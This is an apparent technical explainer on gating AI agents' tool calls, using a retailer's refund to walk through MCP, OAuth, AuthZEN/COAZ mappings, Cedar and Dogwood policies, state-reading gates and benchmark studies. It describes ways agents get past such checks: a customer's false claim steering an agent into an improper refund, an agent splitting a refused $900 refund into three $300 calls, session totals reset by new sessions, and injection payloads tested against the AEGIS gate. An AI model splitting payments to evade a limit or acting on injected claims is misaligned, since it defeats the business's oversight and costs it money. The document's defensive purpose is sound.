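# Checking an AI agent's tool calls against argument values and business state, and holding some for a human decision

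## Background: tool calls, permissions and the checks between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model itself produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how, without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user has to find the document, send the email and update the customer database. With tools, the agent can do this work. A tool is a named function, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", that a developer has made available to the model. A tool call is a structured request to run one of these functions with given arguments, which are values such as the amount of a refund or its recipient.

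Once a refund call runs, money leaves the business. Companies that use agents therefore check calls after the model proposes them and before they take effect. A check that can stop a call at this point is a gate. Much of the technology for gates comes from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may use what. But access control as most companies practise it doesn't stop every bad call, because an agent can be allowed to use a tool and still propose a call that shouldn't run.

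### One call, written out

Take a retailer whose agent answers customers and may refund up to $500 per call. A customer paid $300 for order O-17, and the retailer has since refunded $180 of that. Now the customer writes again, and the agent proposes a further refund of $150. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the proposed call looks like this:

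```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "O-17",
      "amount": 150,
      "currency": "USD"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "refund-agent",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
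    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and the three arguments. The rest is metadata: a request number, the protocol version, and a label for the software that sent the request. The call includes neither the price of the order nor the earlier refund.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. When its maintainers announced the July 2026 revision, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The architecture has three parts. The host is the application that contains the model. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, and the server offers the tools. For the retailer, the server would be a small program in front of the payment system.

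An exchange starts when the client requests a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call, and the server runs the function and returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. Other ways of connecting tools use different formats, but all include a name and a set of arguments.

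The July 2026 revision also removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A server that needs continuity issues an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument on later calls. The protocol therefore won't carry last week's $180 into today's request, and a gate that depends on that figure has to get it from the retailer's own records.

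### Permission to use a tool

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines OAuth as a framework that lets an application obtain limited access to a protected resource, either on behalf of the resource's owner or on its own behalf. The application receives an access token, a credential that it attaches to each request. The token carries scopes, which are short labels for what it covers. The refund agent's token might carry a scope named `refunds:write`.

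The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are optional. A server that adopts them returns HTTP status code 401 when a token is missing or invalid. If the token is valid but its scopes are too narrow, the server should return 403 and list the scopes the operation needs, so that the client can request a broader token.

OAuth scopes are coarse. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell note in the OAuth standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope is enough for "read access to a profile" but cannot express "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". They add a field where the application specifies the payment it wants to make, with amount, currency, creditor and account number. The user consents to exactly those details, and the servers enforce them.

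This works well when a person approves one known payment in advance. A refund agent's token, however, has to cover orders that do not yet exist when the authorization server issues it. MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from a request's arguments, so the retailer could require a special scope for refunds above some amount. The $150 refund for O-17 would probably fall below that amount, so the requirement would not affect it.

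Companies commonly use two models of access control. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns people or programs to those roles, so anyone with the role "refund clerk" may issue refunds. Attribute-based access control is more flexible. The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as deciding on a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. The retailer's limit can be written as a policy that permits the operation if the subject is the refund agent and the amount is at most $500.

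That definition allows a stricter policy that treats "amount paid" and "amount already refunded" as attributes of the order and compares them with the amount in the call. In practice, somebody has to think of the rule, and somebody has to make sure both figures are present and current when the system decides. If neither happens, an attribute-based system will approve the $150, just as a role-based one would.

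### Enforcement points and decision points

Larger systems split access control between two components. The enforcement point intercepts the call, the decision point evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and the enforcement point carries it out. A company can then keep its rules in one place, apply them to many applications, and change a limit without changing the refund tool's code.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardized the messages between the two. It comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains identity standards. A request has a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource (what is acted on) and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. The decision point returns a single true or false and may attach reasons.

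To connect this with MCP, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, drafted a translation. The enforcement point is either the MCP server itself or a gateway, an intermediary between clients and servers. Each participating tool comes with a mapping that tells the enforcement point which arguments, and which facts from the access token, go into which part of the request. A retailer might write its mapping so that the O-17 call produces this:

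```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "support@retailer.example" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "O-17" },
  "context":  { "agent": "refund-agent", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The subject is the account on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent's own identity goes in the context, and the draft requires it there for autonomous agents. This is already much more than a scope can do. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, describes the profile as a way to decide whether this agent, acting for this user, may call this tool with these arguments. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) introduced two later drafts that extend the method from tool calls to every kind of MCP message and to other protocols.

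Still, the request above includes the order's number but not its history. Gazitt and colleagues point out that many authorization systems keep no data of their own and depend on the enforcement point to pass in every relevant attribute. The standard doesn't specify where a decision point gets its information. Given this request and a $500 limit, a decision point returns "true", which is correct under its rules. To get a different answer, the retailer must either add the paid and refunded amounts to the request or have the decision point look them up.

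### Why permission does not settle the matter

The gap is more serious for agents than for older software because an agent's proposals depend on whatever text it has just read. Olivier connects this with the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which someone tricks a component into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The customer who placed order O-17 can't issue refunds, but the agent can, and a message claiming that the first refund never arrived may be enough to make it issue a second.

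A wrong refund may also be an honest mistake, as when the agent looks up the $300 price and overlooks the $180. The token, scope and role are the same whether a refund is dishonest, mistaken or proper, so checking credentials can't distinguish these calls.

It helps to separate three questions about a call.

The tool's input schema determines whether a call is *well formed*. The order number must be text, the amount must be a number, and all the required fields must be present. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate notes, schemas may now include conditions, so a retailer could require a photo reference whenever the stated reason is damage. A schema can also cap the amount at $500. However, it applies only to the contents of the call, and the contents of the O-17 call are valid.

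Tokens, scopes, roles and attributes determine whether a caller may use a tool. A contributor to the OpenID AuthZEN mailing list's *Updated COAZ proposal* thread used a file-reading tool to show that permission to call a tool is separate from permission to read a particular file with it. The refund agent has both kinds of permission, assuming that O-17 is among the orders it may handle.

*Is this call right, given its values and the facts?* The call fails this check. With $180 already refunded, another $150 would bring the total to $330, which is $30 more than the customer paid. At most $120 can still be refunded. Finding this out takes one addition, one comparison and two figures from the order's record. Those figures are part of the business state, the facts held outside the call that bear on whether it should run.

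The standards separate the first of these questions from the others. In AuthZEN, a malformed request produces an error, never a denial. MCP also reports unknown tools and malformed requests as protocol errors. For out-of-range values and breaches of business logic, the server instead returns readable text so that the model can correct itself. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a departure date in the past. Similarly, a refund server could reply that only $120 of O-17 is still refundable, and the agent could try again with that amount. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs but does not supply the business logic, so the retailer has to work out what counts as valid input for a refund.

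People often call checks of the third kind "semantic", a word with two uses that are easy to confuse. In one use, a semantic check concerns what the values mean for the business, such as whether a sum of 150 dollars exceeds the 120 dollars left on an order. Ordinary code or a policy language can check this with a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In the other use, a language model acts as a judge, reading the proposed call along with rules in plain language and deciding whether the call complies. The O-17 problem needs only arithmetic, so there is no good reason to give it to a model. But a rule such as "offer a goodwill refund only after a really poor experience" can't be reduced to a comparison of two numbers.

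### Allow, deny, hold

A gate can allow, deny or hold a tool call. An allowed call runs as proposed. A denied call never runs, and the gate usually returns a reason that the agent can use. A held call does not run until a person, or someone acting under that person's authority, decides.

Holding a call is the outcome that fits existing standards least well. The AuthZEN answer is true or false, so a call waiting for a manager has to count as false until the manager decides. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has since approved a working draft, the Access Request and Approval Profile, for cases where policy cannot authorize an action yet because something is missing, such as an approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and suggests that applications show confirmation prompts to the user. That is sensible advice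 for a programmer working with an agent at their own desk. In the retailer's case, however, the user is the customer, who would presumably be happy to confirm the $150. Somebody else has to decide, perhaps a manager, who may give up the extra $30 to keep the customer or may refuse.

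## Rules that read the arguments of a call

The retailer's $500 limit is a rule about one argument. To enforce it, someone has to write the rule in a form that software can evaluate, and a component on the path to the payment system has to supply the amount. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service for this called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Its documentation uses a refund tool as the standard example, which needs few changes to fit the O-17 call.

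### A refund through Amazon's gateway

The agent sends its calls through AgentCore Gateway, which intercepts each one before the tool runs. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway reads two things: the MCP call and the caller's access token. The token is a JSON Web Token, a signed set of statements ("claims") about the user. From these the gateway builds a request for the policy engine, which is the decision point. For O-17 the request would look roughly like this:

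```
principal  AgentCore::OAuthUser::"support@retailer.example"
           (tag from the token: username = "refund-agent")
action     AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund"
resource   AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
context    { "input": { "order_id": "O-17", "amount": 150, "currency": "USD" } }
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the arguments are in `context.input`. The resource is always the gateway, so the order is just another string argument.

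The policy engine evaluates rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. AWS has since extended Cedar into a larger language, Dogwood, but AWS's *Policy authoring guide* confirms that every valid Cedar policy still works. A Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that names the principal, action and resource, and usually a condition. The retailer could start with two:

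```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
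) when { context.input.currency != "USD" };
```

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine combines permit and forbid rules. If any forbid rule matches, the engine denies the call. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. The engine therefore denies a refund of $600, which matches neither rule, and a refund of 150 euros, which matches both. It allows the O-17 refund of $150, which matches only the permit rule, even though the amount is $30 too high.

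It is easy to make small mistakes even in rules this short and readable. The requirement on the same AWS page is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule there is `context.input.amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500.

Mistakes that involve several rules are harder to see. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The forbid overrides the permit, so the permit never has any effect. AWS catches this with Cedar Analysis, which turns rules into logical formulas and searches them for conflicts, permits that can never match, and edits that let through more calls than before. This analysis is feasible because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state. But Cedar Analysis can only compare rules with each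 other and with the schema of the tool being called, so it can't detect that someone typed "less than 500" when the retailer meant "at most 500".

A deterministic rule can still give the wrong result if the model supplies a wrong value. The AWS post points out that the model can't change the claims in a token, but it does write the arguments. Yet one of the post's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from `context.input`. If the agent misreads the date, or a customer persuades it to enter a later one, the forbid rule doesn't match and the refund goes through.

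### Whole numbers and decimals

The gateway generates a Cedar type for every argument from the tool's input schema. AWS's *Schema constraints* gives the mapping:

| Type in the tool's schema | Type in Cedar |
|---|---|
| string | String |
| boolean | Bool |
| integer | Long |
| number | Decimal |

The permit above works if the schema declares `amount` as an integer. A retailer that wants to refund $149.99 has to declare it as a number, and then `<=` no longer applies. In Cedar's operator reference, the familiar comparison signs work only on Long values, and decimals have functions of their own. The condition becomes:

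```
context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.00"))
```

The author has to write the limit as text inside `decimal()`, because Cedar has no other notation for it. According to Cedar's guide to data types, a decimal can have at most four digits after the point and a value within roughly plus or minus 922 trillion, the range of a 64-bit integer divided by 10,000. The notation is awkward to type, but decimals suit money because they can represent ten cents exactly. Floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store fractions, can't do this, and Cedar doesn't have them.

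The retailer could also keep whole numbers and count in cents, with a limit of 50000. But a Long has no unit, so someone could confuse cents with dollars. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, only a description meant for the model shows that the refund tool's amount is in dollars, and Cedar doesn't evaluate descriptions. A limit of 50000 on that tool would allow a refund of $50,000.

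Another limitation of the tutorial's tool is that its only argument is the amount. A rule with a $1,000 limit allows a test call for $500 and stops one for $2,000, as intended, but no rule could relate either refund to an order, because the call doesn't contain an order number. The designer's choice of arguments therefore limits what a rule can check.

### COAZ: a mapping that comes with the tool

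AgentCore translates every tool call in the same way. Under the AuthZEN group's draft profile for MCP, known as COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), each tool has its own mapping. In the February 2026 version by Tulshibagwale and Olivier, the tool's listing contains the flag `coaz: true`, and its input schema contains a mapping. For the refund tool it could be:

```json
"x-coaz-mapping": {
  "subject":  [{ "type": "'user'",  "id": "token.sub" }],
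  "resource": [{ "type": "'order'", "id": "params.arguments.order_id" }],
  "context":  [{ "agent": "token.client_id",
                 "amount": "params.arguments.amount",
                 "currency": "params.arguments.currency" }]
}
```

Each value is an expression in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language from Google. `token` stands for the claims in the access token and `params` for the contents of the call, while fixed text goes in single quotes. The mapping leaves out the action, so the enforcement point fills in the tool's name. For the O-17 call, the mapping produces the AuthZEN request shown earlier, in which the order is the resource. Unlike with AgentCore, a decision point that can read order records can therefore fetch the right one.

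Some calls need two permissions. The draft's example is a tool that copies a file. The enforcement point checks whether the user may read the source and whether the user may write to the destination, and the tool runs only if both checks pass.

Under the draft, if an expression refers to an argument that the call doesn't contain, the enforcement point must not run the tool and must return an error. The same applies if the enforcement point can't reach the decision point.

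Still, COAZ allows policy to be hidden in the mapping. In the draft's money-transfer example, the mapping labels a transfer "high" sensitivity if the amount is above 10,000 and "standard" otherwise. That threshold is a business rule, but it sits in the tool's definition, so a compliance officer who reads only the rules at the decision point won't find it. The draft also warns that if no component on the call's path processes the mapping, no AuthZEN check takes place and only the other controls, such as OAuth scopes, remain.

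The details of COAZ are still changing. The drafts that Tulshibagwale and Olivier announced in July changed the notation from `params.arguments.id` to `$params.customerId` and added a default mapping for each MCP method. A retailer that adopted COAZ today would probably have to rewrite its mappings at least once.

### Missing fields, currencies and account numbers

Most of the trouble with argument rules comes from calls that their authors didn't picture. Suppose the refund tool has an optional argument, `item_returned`, and the retailer wants no refund unless it is true:

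```
forbid( ... ) unless { context.input.item_returned == true };
```

If the agent leaves the argument out, Cedar can't evaluate the condition in the forbid rule. According to Cedar's security guide, the engine ignores a rule that produces an error, so only the permit rule applies and the refund runs. One Cloud Please describes the same failure in a rule meant to protect an administrators' endpoint. The author had expected the calling software to send a key with the value "false", but the software omitted the key and the connection went through.

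The remedy is to test for the field first, with the `has` operator that AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends for optional fields:

```
forbid( ... ) unless {
  context.input has item_returned && context.input.item_returned == true
};
```

Cedar also ignores a permit that produces an error, but this is harmless because a missing permit lets nothing through. So it is safer to put a necessary condition in the permit than to rely on a forbid. Validating rules against a schema also helps, since Cedar's validator flags any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that it is present. AgentCore requires this validation, so the problem mainly affects teams that run Cedar without a schema.

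A better rule therefore fixes the missing field but can't detect a false value. If the agent writes `true` while the parcel is still at the customer's house, the call passes the rule, and only the warehouse's records can show that the value is false.

A rule that checks an amount without its currency can be partly fixed. A refund limit of 500 is worth a few dollars in yen and more than $1,500 in Kuwaiti dinars. In COAZ's money-transfer example, the tool takes a currency, but the test for amounts above 10,000 doesn't use it, so a transfer of 9,000 dinars would count as "standard". AWS avoids this problem elsewhere in AgentCore. AWS's *Amount* defines a monetary type that requires a currency code and accepts only US dollars.

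The retailer can do the same by making `currency` a required argument and writing a separate limit for each currency it trades in. If the tool takes no currency because the payment system uses the original order's currency, that currency is in the order record, and a rule that reads only the call can't find it. A single dollar limit for all currencies would need an exchange rate, which isn't in the call either.

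A rule that lists account numbers can miss one that is formatted differently. Suppose the refund tool can pay into a bank account, and a forbid rule lists accounts linked to fraud, including `DE89370400440532013000`. The agent copies the number from a customer's message as `DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00`. A bank would treat these as the same account, but Cedar compares strings character by character, so the rule doesn't match.

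The retailer could make the schema reject account numbers with spaces, or clean up the call before the rules check it. AgentCore lets developers attach an interceptor, a function that can rewrite a request. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, explains that the gateway runs the interceptor before the Cedar policies. The gateway then calls the tool with the rewritten request, so the bank receives the same account number that the rules checked. A list of approved accounts is safer here than a list of banned ones, because a number in an unfamiliar format leads to a refusal rather than a payment.

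All this works when the same account number is written in two ways, but not when an account has two unrelated identifiers, such as an international account number and a phone number registered for instant payments. Confirming that both belong to the same account requires the bank or a customer record that links them.

### Arguments made of text

Some arguments are whole sentences or small programs. If an agent can send any SQL query to the order database, the part a rule needs to check is inside one long string. Cedar has few ways to check such a string. According to AWS's *Limitations*, it has no regular expressions, the standard notation for text patterns, only a `like` operator with `*` as a wildcard. A rule that forbids `*DROP TABLE*` misses `drop table`, although SQL treats the two the same.

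*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate built to catch dangerous text in arguments. The gate intercepts the model's tool calls, and a central service checks them in three steps. It first collects the strings in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. It treats a call that exceeds either limit as suspicious, so burying a command deeper doesn't help an attacker. It then compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories, including SQL injection (database commands smuggled into an input), shell commands, personal data and paths to sensitive files. Finally, it checks the arguments against the operator's policies, which are written as JSON Schemas. AEGIS blocks calls that violate a policy, holds high-risk calls for a person to decide on and lets the rest run.

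Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks built from techniques described in a security guide and in earlier benchmarks. They were 11 SQL injections, 11 prompt injections, 8 shell injections, 7 attempts to escape from a permitted folder, 6 attempts to read sensitive files, 3 deeply nested payloads and 2 attempts to send data out. AEGIS stopped all 48. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate SQL queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common injection trick. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes at least a second to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

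The speed result is convincing, but the detection rate is weaker evidence because the same people chose the attacks and wrote the patterns, and both draw on known techniques. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of calls. An agent that writes many queries containing "or" would have a false-alarm rate far above 1.2%, unless the operator made an exception for that tool.

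The paper's own sample policy shows how hard it is to check text with patterns. It blocks any query that contains one of seven upper-case words, including `DROP`, `DELETE` and `CREATE`. As printed, it lets the lower-case versions through, although the pattern scan may still catch them, and it blocks a harmless query that mentions a column named `CREATED_AT`. More patterns would help a little. Replacing the SQL tool with one that takes an order number and returns that order would help much more, because there would be no query to inspect. No pattern can tell whether a claim in free text is true, so a claim such as "the customer says the parcel never came" has to be checked against the carrier's records.

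AEGIS would not flag the O-17 call. It extracts the strings "O-17" and "USD" for its pattern scan. The scan skips the amount because it is a number, and a schema policy with a $500 cap would accept the amount.

### Three refunds of $300

One of AEGIS's patterns matches calls that send more than five kilobytes of data to an outside address. An agent could send twelve kilobytes of customer records without triggering it by splitting them into three calls of four kilobytes each, though the scan for personal data might still catch them.

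An agent can get around a refund limit in the same way. A customer demands a $900 refund, the agent proposes it, and the policy engine refuses because the limit is $500. The agent then proposes three $300 refunds, one after another. Each call matches the permit and no forbid, so the retailer pays out $900. This can happen without bad intent, since a model trying to help could easily respond to the refusal by splitting the refund into smaller payments.

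A lower limit doesn't solve this. With a limit of $100 the agent needs nine calls, and in general it can pay out any total *T* under a limit *L* in *T*/*L* calls, rounded up. A more complex condition doesn't solve it either. The three calls have the same tool, order, amount and currency, so a deterministic rule that reads only these can't allow the first and stop the second. According to InfoQ's (2026) report on Dogwood, Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. Auditors value that property, but it is what prevents the rule from treating a repeated call differently.

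AWS added Dogwood for rules of this kind. A Dogwood rule can have a `when temporal` clause, which reads a record of the agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that adds up the amounts of recent transfers and forbids the one that would bring the total to 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the rule forbids the third. A similar rule for refunds would stop the second $300 refund, which would bring the total to $600.

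According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, however, that record covers only one session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours. The caller also supplies the session's identifier and can reset the total by starting a new session, and AWS warns against relying on such a limit to stop a determined caller. If a customer split the demand over three chats on three days, the rule would not add the amounts together. It would also miss the $180 that the retailer refunded on O-17 last week. The rule needs the running total from the retailer's payment records.

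## Rules that read the state of the business

A gate that can read the payment records will stop the $150 refund on O-17. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function of three inputs:

*g*(tool name, arguments, current records) → {allow, reject}

The function only reads. It changes no records and calls no language model. After a rejection, the agent receives a reason in place of the tool's result. For the refund tool, the function could be:

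```python
def refund_gate(tool, args, records):
    if tool != "issue_refund":
        return "allow"
    order = records.get_order(args["order_id"])
    left = order.paid - order.refunded
    if args["amount"] > left:
        return f"reject: only ${left} is still refundable"
    return "allow"
```

For O-17, `left` is 300 − 180 = 120, so the gate rejects the proposed $150.

This rule is still deterministic, but its inputs now include the records, so the same call can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. To explain a decision later, the retailer has to log the figures the gate used as well as the call.

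### Status, totals, limits and dates

The simplest fact to check is a record's status. A tool that cancels orders might require that the order has not shipped, and a tool that issues refunds might require that the customer's payment has cleared.

Running totals take more thought because someone has to decide what to add up. The function above adds up the refunds on one order, but it would still allow the three $300 refunds on a $900 order, since the total never exceeds the price. To prevent this, the retailer needs another rule, such as a limit of $500 per order on refunds without a manager's approval. Because the total comes from the payment records, starting a new chat doesn't reset it. A customer with ten orders could still collect $500 on each, so the retailer may also want to limit the total per customer.

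A credit limit caps the amount a customer owes, a running total that can also go down when the customer pays. Suppose the retailer sells to businesses on account, and a café with a limit of $5,000 owes $4,200. The agent may accept an order for $800 but not one for $900. The $4,200 has to include orders that the retailer has accepted but not yet invoiced. Otherwise the agent could accept several $800 orders from the café in one afternoon.

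Some rules depend on the calendar. Many companies have change freezes, periods when nobody may alter important systems, and the retailer might freeze its price list from late November until January. The gate then needs today's date from a clock that the caller can't set. For this reason, Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, take the time from the system that holds the records. A check on a 90-day refund window should likewise use the date in the order record, so that the agent can't affect the result by misreading the date.

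The state that a rule checks can include the agent's own earlier calls. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Nobody can write the recipient and amount into a rule beforehand, because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction history. But a rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a refund only to a sender and for an amount that appear in that list.

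Several systems support rules like this. The agent-building toolkit described in AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* passes the whole message history of a run to the rules, so a rule can require approval after a certain number of writes or stop spending at a ceiling. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the history to a fixed set of records, one of which shows whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If there is only the agent's word that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores it.

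Like Dogwood's record of a session, though, a conversation's history misses refunds made elsewhere, including those by employees and other agents.

### An experiment with airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document and has tools that change bookings. These tools carry out any well-formed call without reporting an error, even one that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify for cancellation. After each run, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the correct state. Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the database was wrong but no tool had raised an error.

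The first gate blocks cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flown segments don't permit. The second checks baggage changes against the customer's allowance. The third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks writes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, and gpt-4.1 played the customers. Each of the 50 tasks ran five times with the gates and five times without. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without gates to 105 (42.0%) with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks five times out of five with gates, compared with 8% without.

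The gain appeared mostly on the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked a tool call, as would be expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking rather than the customer's claims. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent's actions, but the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

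Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and measured the effect of removing one gate at a time. This part of the study included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, which they left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Firings | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
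| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A refund gate with the same error rate would turn away twenty customers with valid claims for each improper refund it stopped. Determinism doesn't help, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time.

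The evidence for the cancellation gate is weaker than it looks. Reddy and colleagues credit the gate with almost all of the gain, and it is the only one whose removal made results worse. But removing it lowered the score by just 2 points, which is hard to square with a total gain of more than 12. The 161 firings come from repeated runs of the same few tasks, so they are much weaker evidence than 161 separate cases would be. A block counted as correct whenever the reference solution lacked the blocked call, but a call can be missing from that solution without breaching policy.

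As a control, Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already check many of the rules and return an error if a call breaks one. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 with them. The difference is within the range of chance, and a bug in the gates explains most of it. Likewise, if the retailer's payment system already refuses refunds above the price paid, a gate with the same rule would add very little.

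A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the airline gates. The size of this gain is very uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and there was no replication. The model also did worse on three tasks where gates fired. The gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs, so it was still attempting forbidden writes.

The design isolates the effect of the gates well, because the two conditions differ in nothing else. It is less useful for predicting how gates would perform elsewhere, because Reddy and colleagues wrote them from the airline's policy and used the same 50 tasks to choose and test them. The replication changed the seeds but not the tasks. On eight tasks selected for having many violations, the gain was 30 points, so the result depends heavily on how often the tasks lead an agent to break a rule. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether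 a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the reason given with each rejection rather than from the block itself.

### Telling the agent, or stopping it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested some of these alternatives on the same airline benchmark. They had a language model turn the policy into 16 rules and applied the rules in three ways to an agent based on the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 runs for each:

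| Condition | Success | Forbidden writes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 26 |
| Agent sees the relevant state after it reads or changes a record | 52% | 4 |
| Agent gets a warning, but an identical second call runs | 49% | 8 |
| Gate blocks the call | 54% | 0 |

The last three success rates are too close to rank, but the differences in forbidden writes are clearer. After a warning, the agent sometimes gave in and repeated the call when the customer kept pressing. A retailer that mainly wants fewer mistakes could get much of the benefit by showing the agent the refundable balance, but it needs the gate if the limit has to hold every time.

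The gate made no clear difference to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 73% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Without the gate, that model broke one of the 16 rules in only 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its errors were wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in calls that the policy allowed, which eligibility rules can't catch.

Yu and colleagues also compiled the benchmark's policies into gates, and their retail result complicates the control experiment. Task success was about the same with the gates (50.2%) as without them (52.4%), but the share of writes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the blocked calls were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. The retail tools check whether an order is still pending but not whether the customer confirmed the change, and the final database is the same either way. If the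 policy is read more loosely, so that one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the share falls only from 13.6% to 5.3%.

Yu and colleagues also found an error in a rule that the compiler wrote from a telephone company's policy. The policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request, but the rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time anyone should send one. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. In the successful runs, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The retailer could test its own rules on last month's refunds in the same way. AI SDK offers a similar test on live traffic, a "shadow mode" that logs what the rules would have decided but lets every call run.

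### Getting the figures to the gate

A correct rule still gives wrong answers if its figures are wrong. If the decision point looks up the figures itself, it can use a local copy or a live query. AI SDK relies on Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, which can load data when it starts, download fresh copies at intervals or query another service during each decision. A live query gives a current answer, but it can fail and is slower than a local copy, which keeps working if the network fails.

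A copy that is ten minutes old is usually good enough for a list of employees' roles, but it may not be for refunds. Suppose the retailer refreshes the gate's copy of the payment records every night. The agent refunds $180 on O-17 in the morning and proposes another $150 in the afternoon. The copy still shows no refunds, so the gate calculates that $300 is left and allows the call.

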